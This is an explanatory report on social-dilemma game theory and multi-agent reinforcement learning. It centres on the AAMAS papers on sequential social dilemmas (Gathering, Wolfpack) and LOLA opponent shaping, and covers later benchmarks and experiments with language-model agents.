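# Sequential social dilemmas and opponent shaping at the AAMAS conference

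## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the AAMAS conference

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of artificial intelligence that studies programs learning by trial and error in the same environment, each from its own rewards. When those rewards partly conflict, each program can keep improving its own position and all of them can still end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Two papers presented at the International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS) underlie much of the later work on when agents that learn only for their own benefit come to cooperate. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) asked what social behaviour emerges when such agents each apply a standard learning rule. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, presented at AAMAS in 2018, Foerster, Chen and colleagues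 (2017) asked how reciprocity could arise among self-interested agents and proposed a different rule.

### Four payoffs, three games

In a social dilemma, temptation or fear gives each party a reason not to cooperate, although all do better if all cooperate. The simplest models are matrix games. Two players choose at the same moment between cooperating and defecting, and a table lists what each receives in each of the four possible outcomes. Four letters stand for one player's payoffs: R for mutual cooperation (the "reward"), P for mutual defection (the "punishment"), S for cooperating with a defector (the "sucker" payoff) and T for defecting on a cooperator (the "temptation"). Leibo and colleagues, who took the formulation from earlier work, count a matrix game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

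1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats being the one who cooperates alone.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R ("greed"), or P > S ("fear"), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma meets all of these conditions. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 4, the first two conditions are 3 > 1 and 3 > 0, and the third is 6 > 4. Greed holds because 4 > 3, and fear because 1 > 0. Defecting therefore earns one point more whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone, even though each player would get 3 instead of 1 if both cooperated.

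| Game | R | P | S | T | Greed (T > R) | Fear (P > S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 | yes | yes |
| Chicken | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | no | yes |

In Chicken, the only motive to defect is greed. A player gets the highest payoff by defecting against a cooperator, but mutual defection is the worst outcome, so a player who is sure the other will defect does better to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, the only motive to defect is fear. Nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, so a player defects only when unsure that the other will cooperate.

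### Playing more than once

Repetition changes the prisoner's dilemma if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that this backward reasoning leads players who fully share that knowledge to defect from the first round. In the open-ended version, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a player's move in one round can affect how the other player moves in later rounds.

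The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future payoffs count. A payoff t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t. Against a player who follows tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − γ). Defecting forever brings 4 once and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating forever is at least as good as defecting forever when γ is at least 1/3, and the same threshold applies when comparing it with alternating defection and cooperation. Above this threshold, two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium.

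Tit-for-tat owes much of its reputation to computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, where it held up well against a wide range of strategies written by people, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* recounts. Dafoe and colleagues attribute its success to four traits that Axelrod identified: it starts by cooperating, punishes defection, forgives once the other player cooperates again, and is easy for others to understand. They also list it, loosely, among the repeated game's subgame-perfect equilibria, which remain equilibria after any history of play. After a single accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, and when γ is above 1/3 the player due to retaliate would gain by cooperating instead. This explains the interest in "generous" tit-for-tat,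 which forgives some defections.

Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, since nobody gains by cooperating alone with someone who will never respond, but it is one of a great many. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, summarize the folk theorem of game theory as saying that, over a long enough horizon, nearly any individually rational payoff can be achieved in a Nash equilibrium. "Individually rational" means no lower than what a player can secure without the other's help, which is 1 in the matrix above. Equilibrium payoffs can therefore average anywhere from about 1 each to 3 each, and some equilibria give one player more than the other. Equilibrium analysis alone does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach. That also depends on how they get there, which for artificial agents means their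 learning rule.

### How one agent learns, and what changes with two

A reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to increase the discounted sum of future rewards. The 2017 and 2018 papers use two different ways of doing this.

Q-learning works through the value of actions. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it sees a reward r and a new situation s′, and corrects the estimate:

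Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′, minus the agent's old estimate. The learning rate α sets how much of this difference is added to the estimate. For example, if α is 0.1, the old estimate is 2, and the reward plus discounted value is 3, the new estimate is 2.1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore. Leibo and colleagues used deep Q-networks, which replace the table of estimates with a neural network.

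Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly by changing its parameters (in a neural network, its weights). They estimate the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which expected reward rises fastest, and take a small step in that direction. In practice, the agent plays a number of episodes and makes the actions that preceded high returns more probable. Foerster and colleagues built on these methods.

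A matrix game gives such an agent very little to observe. The more general setting is the Markov game, which has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and all players' actions, and a reward function for each player. Each player may see only part of the state. A matrix game is the special case with one state. People fishing from the same lake, an example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, can be modelled as a Markov game in which the state is the stock of fish, an action is the size of a catch, and the catches together determine both today's rewards and how many fish are left to breed. Defection here means overfishing, which is a pattern in a player's policy over many steps rather than a single action. Leibo and colleagues built their notion of a sequential social dilemma on that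 observation.

The rules of an environment normally stay fixed for a single learner, but they can change when a second agent is learning too. In Stag Hunt with the payoffs above, let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half and worse when p is below it. An agent may correctly learn to cooperate, but if p falls below one half a few thousand steps later, its past experience favors the wrong action. When the agent adapts, it changes the learning problem for its partner in turn. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Standard single-agent algorithms assume a stationary environment and often fail without one. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) name non-stationarity as one of the two main difficulties when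 agents learn separately, along with the multiplicity of equilibria.

A naive learner carries on regardless. It improves its own reward while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. In the notation of Foerster and colleagues, where V¹ is agent 1's expected discounted return and θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' policy parameters, the naive update is

θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇V¹(θ¹, θ²)

with the gradient taken over θ¹ only and δ as the step size. The one-shot prisoner's dilemma makes the omission easy to see. If the agents cooperate with probabilities p₁ and p₂, agent 1's expected payoff simplifies to 1 − p₁ + 3p₂. Its own parameter has a slope of −1 everywhere, so it cooperates less and less, and agent 2 does the same for the same reason. Starting from one half each, they slide from 2 points apiece to 1. The other agent's behaviour matters three times as much to agent 1 as its own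 does, yet the term 3p₂ never enters its update, because p₂ is not its to set.

An agent cannot influence p₂ in a one-shot game, but it can in a repeated one. Wolfe and Plotkin analyse the repeated case for strategies that depend only on the other player's last move. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, and let r be the partner's degree of reciprocity, meaning how much more likely the partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. An extra unit of cooperation then loses the agent c and returns b times r, so the gradient favours cooperating more only when r exceeds c/b. The matrix used here has b = 3 and c = 1, with one point added to every payoff, so the threshold is again 1/3. A naive learner will therefore learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates enough. However, its update ignores the effect of its own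 reciprocity on what the partner learns, and Foerster and colleagues report that two such learners starting from random policies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma defect with high probability.

Naive learning does not always end in mutual defection. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 selfish gradient learners playing each other in a game with c/b of one half. When every agent had the same learning rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When the rates varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.39, it settled on generous tit-for-tat and nearly the best possible collective payoff. In both cases the agents soon stopped forgiving defection, but with mixed rates the slow learners were still highly reciprocal at that point, and the others could profit by adapting to them. The finding concerns large mixed populations and is of little help with two agents training against each other, which is the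 situation in both AAMAS papers.

Leibo and colleagues chose naive learning because they wanted to describe what happens when each agent learns independently. They regarded the shifting environment as a property of real social life that a model should include. Foerster and colleagues, by contrast, saw naive learning as a defect to repair, and their rule, LOLA, adds the term that the naive update lacks.

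### AAMAS and cooperative AI

AAMAS is the main annual conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems. It began in 2002, when two conferences and a workshop on agents merged, and is sponsored by the non-profit International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS). The first meeting, in Bologna, drew 546 submissions, according to IFAAMAS's *About the AAMAS Conference*. The *Charter for the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems* commits the foundation to holding the conference every year for as long as it is viable and useful to the field, and to keeping its finances independent of other organisations. Leibo and colleagues presented their paper in São Paulo in May 2017, and Foerster and colleagues presented theirs in Stockholm in July 2018. The most recent meeting took place in Paphos, Cyprus, in May 2026, and the next will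 be in Hanoi. AAMAS (2026) lists "Learning and Adaptation" as one of eleven main tracks, along with others on game theory, robotics and the simulation of societies. The conference also includes workshops, one of which is on adaptive and learning agents.

Cooperative AI is a newer term for a research programme rather than a method. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues defined it as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. It takes the agents' basic preferences as given, so it doesn't address the problem of aligning a machine's preferences with its owner's intentions. They argued that the field had spent too much effort on games such as chess and Go, which leave no room for cooperation because one side's gain is the other's loss, and they wanted the new programme to turn to social dilemmas instead. A rough keyword count supported their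 criticism. Machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed 10 to 15 percent of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2 percent for economics and 4 percent for other multi-agent research.

The programme openly builds on the two AAMAS papers' line of work. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity backed by a $15 million commitment, runs an online course whose unit *Cooperative Agents* teaches the iterated prisoner's dilemma and opponent shaping (choosing one's behaviour to steer how another agent learns) and assigns a paper on reinforcement learning in sequential social dilemmas. In 2023 the foundation awarded a £10,000 grant for scaling opponent shaping up to more complex games. Some of this reflects the original researchers' own influence, since Leibo and his co-author Thore Graepel helped to write the 2020 agenda, Graepel is now a trustee of the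 foundation, and Leibo and Foerster are advisers. But other researchers use the same vocabulary. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) still takes its definition of the problem from the 2017 paper. In its call for proposals, *Incentivizing Cooperation Among AI Agents*, the foundation asks for versions of opponent shaping that work for agents built on large language models. It warns that the technique is potentially dual-use and says it will not fund projects whose contribution to the risks outweighs their benefit.

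## Gathering and Wolfpack: the 2017 paper on sequential social dilemmas

A player in a matrix game cooperates by choosing the option labelled "cooperate". Leibo and colleagues argued that outside such games, cooperation is usually part of a policy that plays out over time, and that it comes in degrees. People fishing from the same lake, for example, can each overfish a little or a lot. They also don't choose at exactly the same moment, and each can see some, though usually not all, of what the others are starting to do and respond to it.

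Leibo and colleagues accepted that the simpler prisoner's dilemma would be the better model if more realistic models only led to the same conclusions. They argued that a payoff table leaves out how agents learn. An agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect while it learns which of the two earns more reward, and one may be much harder to learn than the other.

### Applying the inequalities to policies

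A sequential social dilemma (SSD) has three parts: a Markov game, a set Πᶜ of policies that count as cooperative, and a set Πᵈ of policies that count as defecting. No policy belongs to both sets. Take a policy πᶜ from the first set and πᵈ from the second, and let V(π, π′) be the discounted return a player can expect from a given starting state when it follows π and the other player follows π′. The four payoffs are then

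R = V(πᶜ, πᶜ), P = V(πᵈ, πᵈ), S = V(πᶜ, πᵈ), T = V(πᵈ, πᶜ)

The Markov game is an SSD if, starting from some states, these four numbers satisfy the inequalities that define a social dilemma in a matrix game.

Cooperation comes in degrees, so Leibo and colleagues classify policies using two thresholds on a measure of social behaviour, α, such as how often a policy attacks the other player. A policy is cooperative if its α is below the first threshold and defecting if its α is above the second. With thresholds of 5 and 20 attacks per hundred steps, for example, a policy that attacks 12 times is neither. Whether a game qualifies as an SSD therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of thresholds.

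Nobody can work out the returns by hand in a game of a thousand moves, so Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation. They called the result an empirical payoff matrix and built it in five steps:

1. Train pairs of agents under different conditions, some that favour peaceful behaviour and some that favour conflict.
2. Label the policies from the peaceful conditions cooperative and the others defecting.
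3. Draw policies from the two sets and let them play each other for an episode, in every combination.
4. Repeat this, averaging the returns for each combination, until the averages settle.
5. Check the averages against the inequalities.

Suppose the average payoffs, using invented numbers, are R = 30, P = 15, S = 5 and T = 40 apples. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection (30 > 15), being exploited (30 > 5), and taking turns exploiting each other (60 > 45). Greed is present because 40 > 30, and fear because 15 > 5, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If a lone cooperator collected 18 apples instead of 5, fear would disappear and the game would be Chicken.

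### The two games

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid. The two agents are naive learners, and each has its own deep Q-network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Each agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and at each step it moves, turns, fires a beam or stands still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay, which controls how scarce apples are. Each agent can fire a beam, and an agent hit twice drops out of the game for a set time. Hitting the other agent earns nothing, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by how often an agent fired while both were in play.

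In Wolfpack, the agents are wolves chasing prey. If one wolf touches the prey while the other is within a certain distance, called the capture radius, both receive a team reward. Otherwise, the lone hunter receives a smaller reward. The rule is based on the idea that two wolves can protect a carcass from scavengers better than one. Here the measure of defection is how often a wolf captures the prey alone.

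After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents were more aggressive when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. Most of these differences appeared early in training, and when aggression changed later, it nearly always rose. In Wolfpack, a larger team reward and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. Some wolves cooperated by meeting first and then hunting together, while others found the prey and waited beside it for their partner.

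When the payoff matrices for Gathering showed a dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and take all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced all three classic dilemmas, depending on the settings. The paper's introduction simplifies these results by describing both games as prisoner's dilemmas. The weaker claim that both games can produce that matrix is enough for the argument, since a modeller who looked only at the matrix would treat them as the same situation.

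### Why larger networks behaved differently

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents instead of the environment. They varied the size of the network, the discount factor, and the number of past experiences each agent stored and learned from (100,000 or a million).

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger network | more | less |
| Higher discount factor (more patience) | more | more |
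| Larger store of experience | less | less |

The first row shows the paper's central result. In Gathering, peaceful apple-picking hardly depends on what the other agent does, while defecting requires aiming a beam at a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier, and cooperating requires coordinating with a partner. A larger network can learn the harder skill, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) added in a plain-language account, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, that larger networks in Gathering were more aggressive however scarce the apples were.

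No adjustment of R, P, S and T would predict this reversal, which supports the claim that matrix games miss something important. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes and did not vary the difficulty of the skills directly, for example by making the beam easier to aim. Other explanations might also fit both games.

Patience made agents more aggressive in Gathering, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma a high discount factor makes it worthwhile to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player, who would punish defection later. Firing in Gathering takes time now but lets an agent collect apples unhindered later, so it appeals more to an agent that values the future. Patient agents stayed peaceful only when apples were very abundant, because one agent couldn't collect them all anyway.

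A larger store of experience gave each agent more examples of how the other behaved. In Gathering, this helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it, and in Wolfpack it helped the wolves coordinate. By contrast, *The Memory Curse* (2026), a study of seven language models in four repeated dilemma games, reports that expanded recall erodes cooperation. But the two kinds of memory are different. The 2017 agents used stored experience to improve a skill during training, while the language models had access to a record of everyone's past decisions as they chose.

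### More than two players

A payoff matrix for two players has four cells, but every additional player adds a dimension. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, therefore used Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. These show what one player earns by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. The invented Gathering numbers give the smallest example, with only one other player. A player earns 5 by cooperating and 15 by defecting if the other defects, and 30 by cooperating and 40 by defecting if the other cooperates.

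*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses these diagrams to define a social dilemma for any number of players. Everyone must do better under full cooperation than under full defection, and a cooperator must do better among cooperators than among defectors. Defecting must also give a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both. The definition omits the old condition about taking turns at exploitation.

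Cleanup and Harvest are five-player games that have become standard. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from a water source, which brings the cleaner no direct reward. In Harvest, an apple regrows only if other apples remain nearby. The chance of regrowth per step is 5 percent with three or more apples nearby, 0.5 percent with one, and zero with none, so a group that picks a patch bare loses it for the rest of the episode.

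### Where the labels come from

The 2017 method has a weakness that adding players would not fix. In Gathering, the "defecting" policies came from agents trained where apples were scarce, and Leibo and colleagues used these same policies to estimate the payoffs in every other version of the game. The payoff matrix for a version with plentiful apples can therefore include a strategy that no agent would learn there. The matrix shows that a dilemma exists between two particular kinds of behaviour, but not that agents in that version face it.

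Hughes and colleagues produced their labels by altering the game. They stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas of Harvest and removed some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) changed the reward instead in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine games that includes neither Gathering nor Wolfpack. They trained cooperators on the group's total reward and defectors on their own, then drew a Schelling diagram for each game. The diagram for Clean Up showed greed, since a player could profit from free-riding once at least three others were cleaning. The diagram for the open version of Harvest showed fear, and a single defector could severely reduce the others' returns.

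Training both kinds of agent in the same game removes the mismatch, but the "cooperators" may still not be good at cooperating. In Clean Up, agents that shared all rewards equally reached an average return of 970. Agents that valued another player's point half as much as their own reached 1,780, probably because they could more easily tell which of their own actions had led to rewards. Purely selfish agents earned nothing. "Cooperative" therefore describes how an agent was trained, and results from such agents may understate what cooperation could achieve.

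Two later papers changed the inequalities in the 2017 definition. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) adds the condition that the group's total reward must rise whenever a player switches to cooperation. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) gives each player separate payoffs, so the definition also covers players with unequal positions. Both still start from two sets of labelled policies.

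SocialJax also speeds up such experiments, training agents at least 50 times faster than Melting Pot, the earlier benchmark from which it took most of its games. Melting Pot addresses another gap in the 2017 design. Agents in that study learned alongside one partner, and the reported levels of aggression describe how they treated that partner. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues (2021) assembled about 85 test scenarios that place trained agents in new social situations. Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) explain in *Melting Pot 2.0* that the agents already know the physical environment, so a poor score reflects difficulty with unfamiliar agents.

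### Agents with other motives

Leibo and colleagues said openly that their agents model only the part of cooperation that arises by habit. Such agents have no sense of fairness and don't deliberate. Hughes and colleagues added a form of fairness by adapting a model from behavioural economics, in which agent i's reward rᵢ becomes

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

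The sums run over the other N − 1 players. (This α is a weight, unrelated to the behaviour measure above.) The α term penalizes an agent for earning less than others and the β term for earning more, which are crude versions of envy and guilt. With α = 5, if one player in a group of five earns 10 and the rest earn 6, each of the rest ends up with a reward of only 1. Since players in a Markov game earn their rewards at different moments, Hughes and colleagues compared running averages that gave recent rewards more weight.

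Guilt solved Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents regularly cleaned, because creating apples for the others reduced their guilt fastest. Envy solved Harvest, where even one envious agent could keep the orchard alive by fining those who overpicked. Each fine took 1 point from the sender and 50 from the target, and the group lost much of its harvest to fines. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared. This suggests that the signal works by immediately penalizing harm that would otherwise show up much later, which naive learners struggle to trace back to its cause. Guilty agents also needed to be grouped with other guilty agents, because selfish players could easily exploit them.

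Fixed weights such as α and β that suit one scale of rewards may fail on another. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) proposed DRIVE, a method that calculates incentives from the rewards themselves. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected tells its neighbours what it has just earned. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus that figure. The first agent adds the difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 0 and 4, a habitual defector announces 4 and its victim replies with 0 − 4 = −4, so the defector ends up with 0 and the victim with 4. The exchange has swapped T and S. Against a cooperator, cooperating now earns 3 and defecting earns 0, while against a defector, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 1.

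The swap works at any reward scale, and DRIVE's level of cooperation barely changed in tests where rewards steadily grew, shrank or jumped. LIO, a rival method in which agents learn what incentives to offer, lost much of its cooperation in three of the four games. DRIVE depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false replies could impose unjustified penalties. Like inequity aversion, it produces cooperation by changing the agents' rewards, so it leaves open whether agents that pursue only their original rewards could learn to cooperate.

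### Language models in the same games

Language models can deliberate, so they can help test whether the agents in the 2017 paper failed out of habit. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed eight recent models in versions of Cleanup and Harvest with hidden rules. Teams of five copies of one model played five rounds of up to 400 steps on the same map. The agents kept notes between rounds but could not talk to each other. In Cleanup, nearly every team relied on fewer cleaners as the rounds went on. One agent wrote that it could "rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting". In Harvest, every team ate everything in the orchard before the round ended.

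The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, kept its orchard productive for much longer than the others because it worked out that waiting would let apples regrow. From the third round on, however, most of its agents concluded that restraint was pointless because the others would strip the patches anyway. They had reasoned their way to the fear motive of the Schelling diagrams. When Guo and colleagues mixed five different models in one team, Claude kept cleaning in Cleanup while the others did almost nothing, which greatly lowered its own score. In Harvest it gave up restraint, and the orchard died as quickly as in the weaker teams. Each game had only three configurations, so the ranking of models is less certain than the decline they had in common.

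*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) returned to Gathering with ten players. It had language models write a program that all ten agents followed, and let the models revise it after seeing the results. Models that were shown only the average reward wrote elaborate combat routines. Those that were also shown measures of equality, sustainability and peace wrote programs that divided the map into territories and never fired. The extra measures made little difference to the total harvest in Gathering, but in Cleanup they raised the better model's efficiency by 54 percent. The experiment is better evidence about coordination than about temptation, because every agent runs the same program and the model aims at their average reward, so no agent can gain by exploiting the rest.

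Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, reintroduced the conflict of interest. They asked three models for both selfish and public-spirited strategies in simpler repeated games, and simulated users who copied whichever setup earned more. On a scale from 0 percent for the worst possible welfare to 100 percent for the best, groups of four in a shared-resource game ended up at 91 percent and groups of 64 at 15 percent. Some small groups consist entirely of cooperators by chance and do well enough for others to imitate them. This hardly ever happens in large groups, where selfish strategies took over in all three games.

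The models in these studies did not train on the games they played. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when models do train on two-player dilemmas, each learning from its own reward with standard naive learning methods, they become greedy without anyone intending it.

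## LOLA: the 2018 paper on shaping another agent's learning

LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) adds a term to the naive update to account for how an agent's behaviour affects what the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues use "opponent" for any other agent, including one that could gain from cooperating.

### Deriving the rule

Instead of V¹(θ¹, θ²), a LOLA agent tries to increase its return against the policy the other agent will have after its next update:

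V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients over agent 1's and agent 2's parameters. The step Δθ² is the naive update seen from agent 2's side, with η as the step size that agent 1 expects agent 2 to use. If the step is small, a first-order expansion gives

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹(θ¹, θ²)

Agent 2's step itself depends on θ¹, because what agent 2 learns depends on how agent 1 treats it. LOLA differentiates through that step, which leads to the update

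θ¹ ← θ¹ + δ ∇₁V¹ + δη (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term after θ¹ is the naive update. In the added term, ∇₂V¹ measures how agent 1's return changes with each of agent 2's parameters, and the matrix ∇₁∇₂V² measures how changing agent 1's policy would alter the direction of agent 2's learning. Their product gives the change to agent 1's policy that would lead agent 2 to learn in a way that raises agent 1's return. The full derivative has another term, because ∇₂V¹ also depends on θ¹, but Foerster and colleagues dropped it to focus on shaping the other agent's learning.

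### A worked example

This example is the report's own, but it uses the paper's payoffs: R = −1, P = −2, S = −3 and T = 0. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. If agent 2 cooperated in the last round, agent 1 cooperates with probability p. Otherwise it defects. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 therefore cooperates in a fraction pq of rounds, and the average returns per round are

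V¹ = −2 − pq + 2q

V² = −2 − q + 2pq

If both probabilities start at 0.5, the slope of V¹ in p is −q = −0.5, so a naive agent 1 reciprocates less. LOLA adds a term to this slope. The slope of V¹ in q is 2 − p = 1.5, and each unit of p raises agent 2's own slope in q by 2, so the added term is 1.5 × 2 × η = 3η. The total slope is then −0.5 + 3η, and agent 1 reciprocates more when η exceeds 1/6.

The slope of agent 2's payoff in q is 2p − 1, so agent 2 gains by cooperating more once p exceeds 0.5. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, LOLA raises p to 0.6, and agent 2 starts learning to cooperate. The naive update would have lowered p to 0.45, and agent 2 would have started learning to defect.

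Predicting the other agent's step is not enough to get this result. Foerster and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and Lesser in which an agent forecasts its opponent's update and learns a best response to it. In the example, the slope such an agent faces is the negative of the q it forecasts, so it is never positive. The agent has a reason to reciprocate only if it treats q as something p can change.

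The added term also depends on memory. If both agents cooperate with fixed probabilities whatever happened before, agent 2's slope in q is −1 for every p because R + P = S + T for these payoffs, so the added term is zero. In the Stag Hunt described earlier, the two sums differ, so an agent could influence what its partner learns even without memory.

However, agent 1 doesn't need to be fair. Once agent 2 always cooperates, V¹ equals −p, so agent 1 would do best with p barely above 0.5. That would leave agent 2 with about −2, only slightly better than mutual defection.

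### Repeated games

In the paper's iterated prisoner's dilemma, a policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Because a policy has so few parameters, Foerster and colleagues could calculate the returns and derivatives exactly. They also tested a version that estimates them from sampled play, as a larger problem would require. They ran training 50 times for each pairing.

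The second game was repeated matching pennies, in which one player wins a point from the other if their coins match and loses a point if they don't. Its only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads half the time.

| Both agents | Tit-for-tat | Average reward, prisoner's dilemma | Equilibrium play, matching pennies | Standard deviation of reward, matching pennies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
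| Naive, exact | 20.8% | −1.98 | 0.0% | 0.37 |
| LOLA, exact | 81.0% | −1.06 | 98.8% | 0.02 |
| Naive, sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 | 13.2% | 0.19 |
| LOLA, sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 | 93.2% | 0.06 |

The rewards are clearer evidence than the tit-for-tat percentages. If a fifth of the naive pairs had settled into cooperation and the rest into defection, their average reward would have been about −1.8, so the 20.8 percent must include behaviour that didn't produce cooperation. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) later obtained similar rewards in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, with −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners.

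According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the appearance of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers. Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich had already produced similar behaviour by training a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then writing a rule for switching between them. LOLA has no such rule, and its agents reciprocated because doing so increased their own expected reward.

In matching pennies, naive learners drifted towards nearly fixed choices that their opponent could exploit, and training never settled. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a LOLA agent anticipates that exploiting its opponent's bias now will leave it open to exploitation after the opponent's next update. In a round-robin tournament against older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest return in the prisoner's dilemma but only a middling return in matching pennies.

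If an agent can gain by anticipating a naive learner, it might also gain by anticipating a LOLA learner, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested this with second-order LOLA, which needs third derivatives because it assumes the opponent uses ordinary LOLA. Each cell in the table gives the row agent's average reward, then the column agent's.

| | Naive | LOLA | Second-order LOLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
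| Naive | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent that switches from naive learning to LOLA gets a higher reward against all three opponents. Against a LOLA agent, switching from LOLA to second-order LOLA lowers an agent's reward from −1.04 to −1.17. Naive learners also get a higher reward against LOLA agents than against each other, though a lower one than the LOLA agent gets. The test covers only gradient-based learning rules, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary using a broader search could exploit LOLA.

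### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game as a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating takes several moves. A red and a blue agent move around a small grid that holds one coin at a time, either red or blue. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. A new coin then appears at random.

If both agents take every coin they can reach, each gains half a point per coin on average and loses half a point from the other's pickups, so it nets zero. If they take only their own colour, each averages half a point per coin. Foerster and colleagues gave the agents recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier moves, and used the sampled version of LOLA. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 percent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour.

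The share fell to about 60 percent when LOLA agents had to infer the opponent's policy from its moves. If both agents collect equally many coins, each averages 0.3 points per coin at 80 percent and 0.1 at 60 percent. Both percentages are unreliable because Zhao, Grosse and colleagues found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) that bugs in the original code make the results irreproducible.

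### What a LOLA agent has to know

The basic rule requires agent 1 to know agent 2's exact parameters, which a real opponent would have little reason to reveal. In opponent modelling, Foerster and colleagues fit a model to the opponent's observed moves and use the model's parameters instead. But many different sets of neural network weights produce the same behaviour, so moves alone cannot identify the opponent's actual weights.

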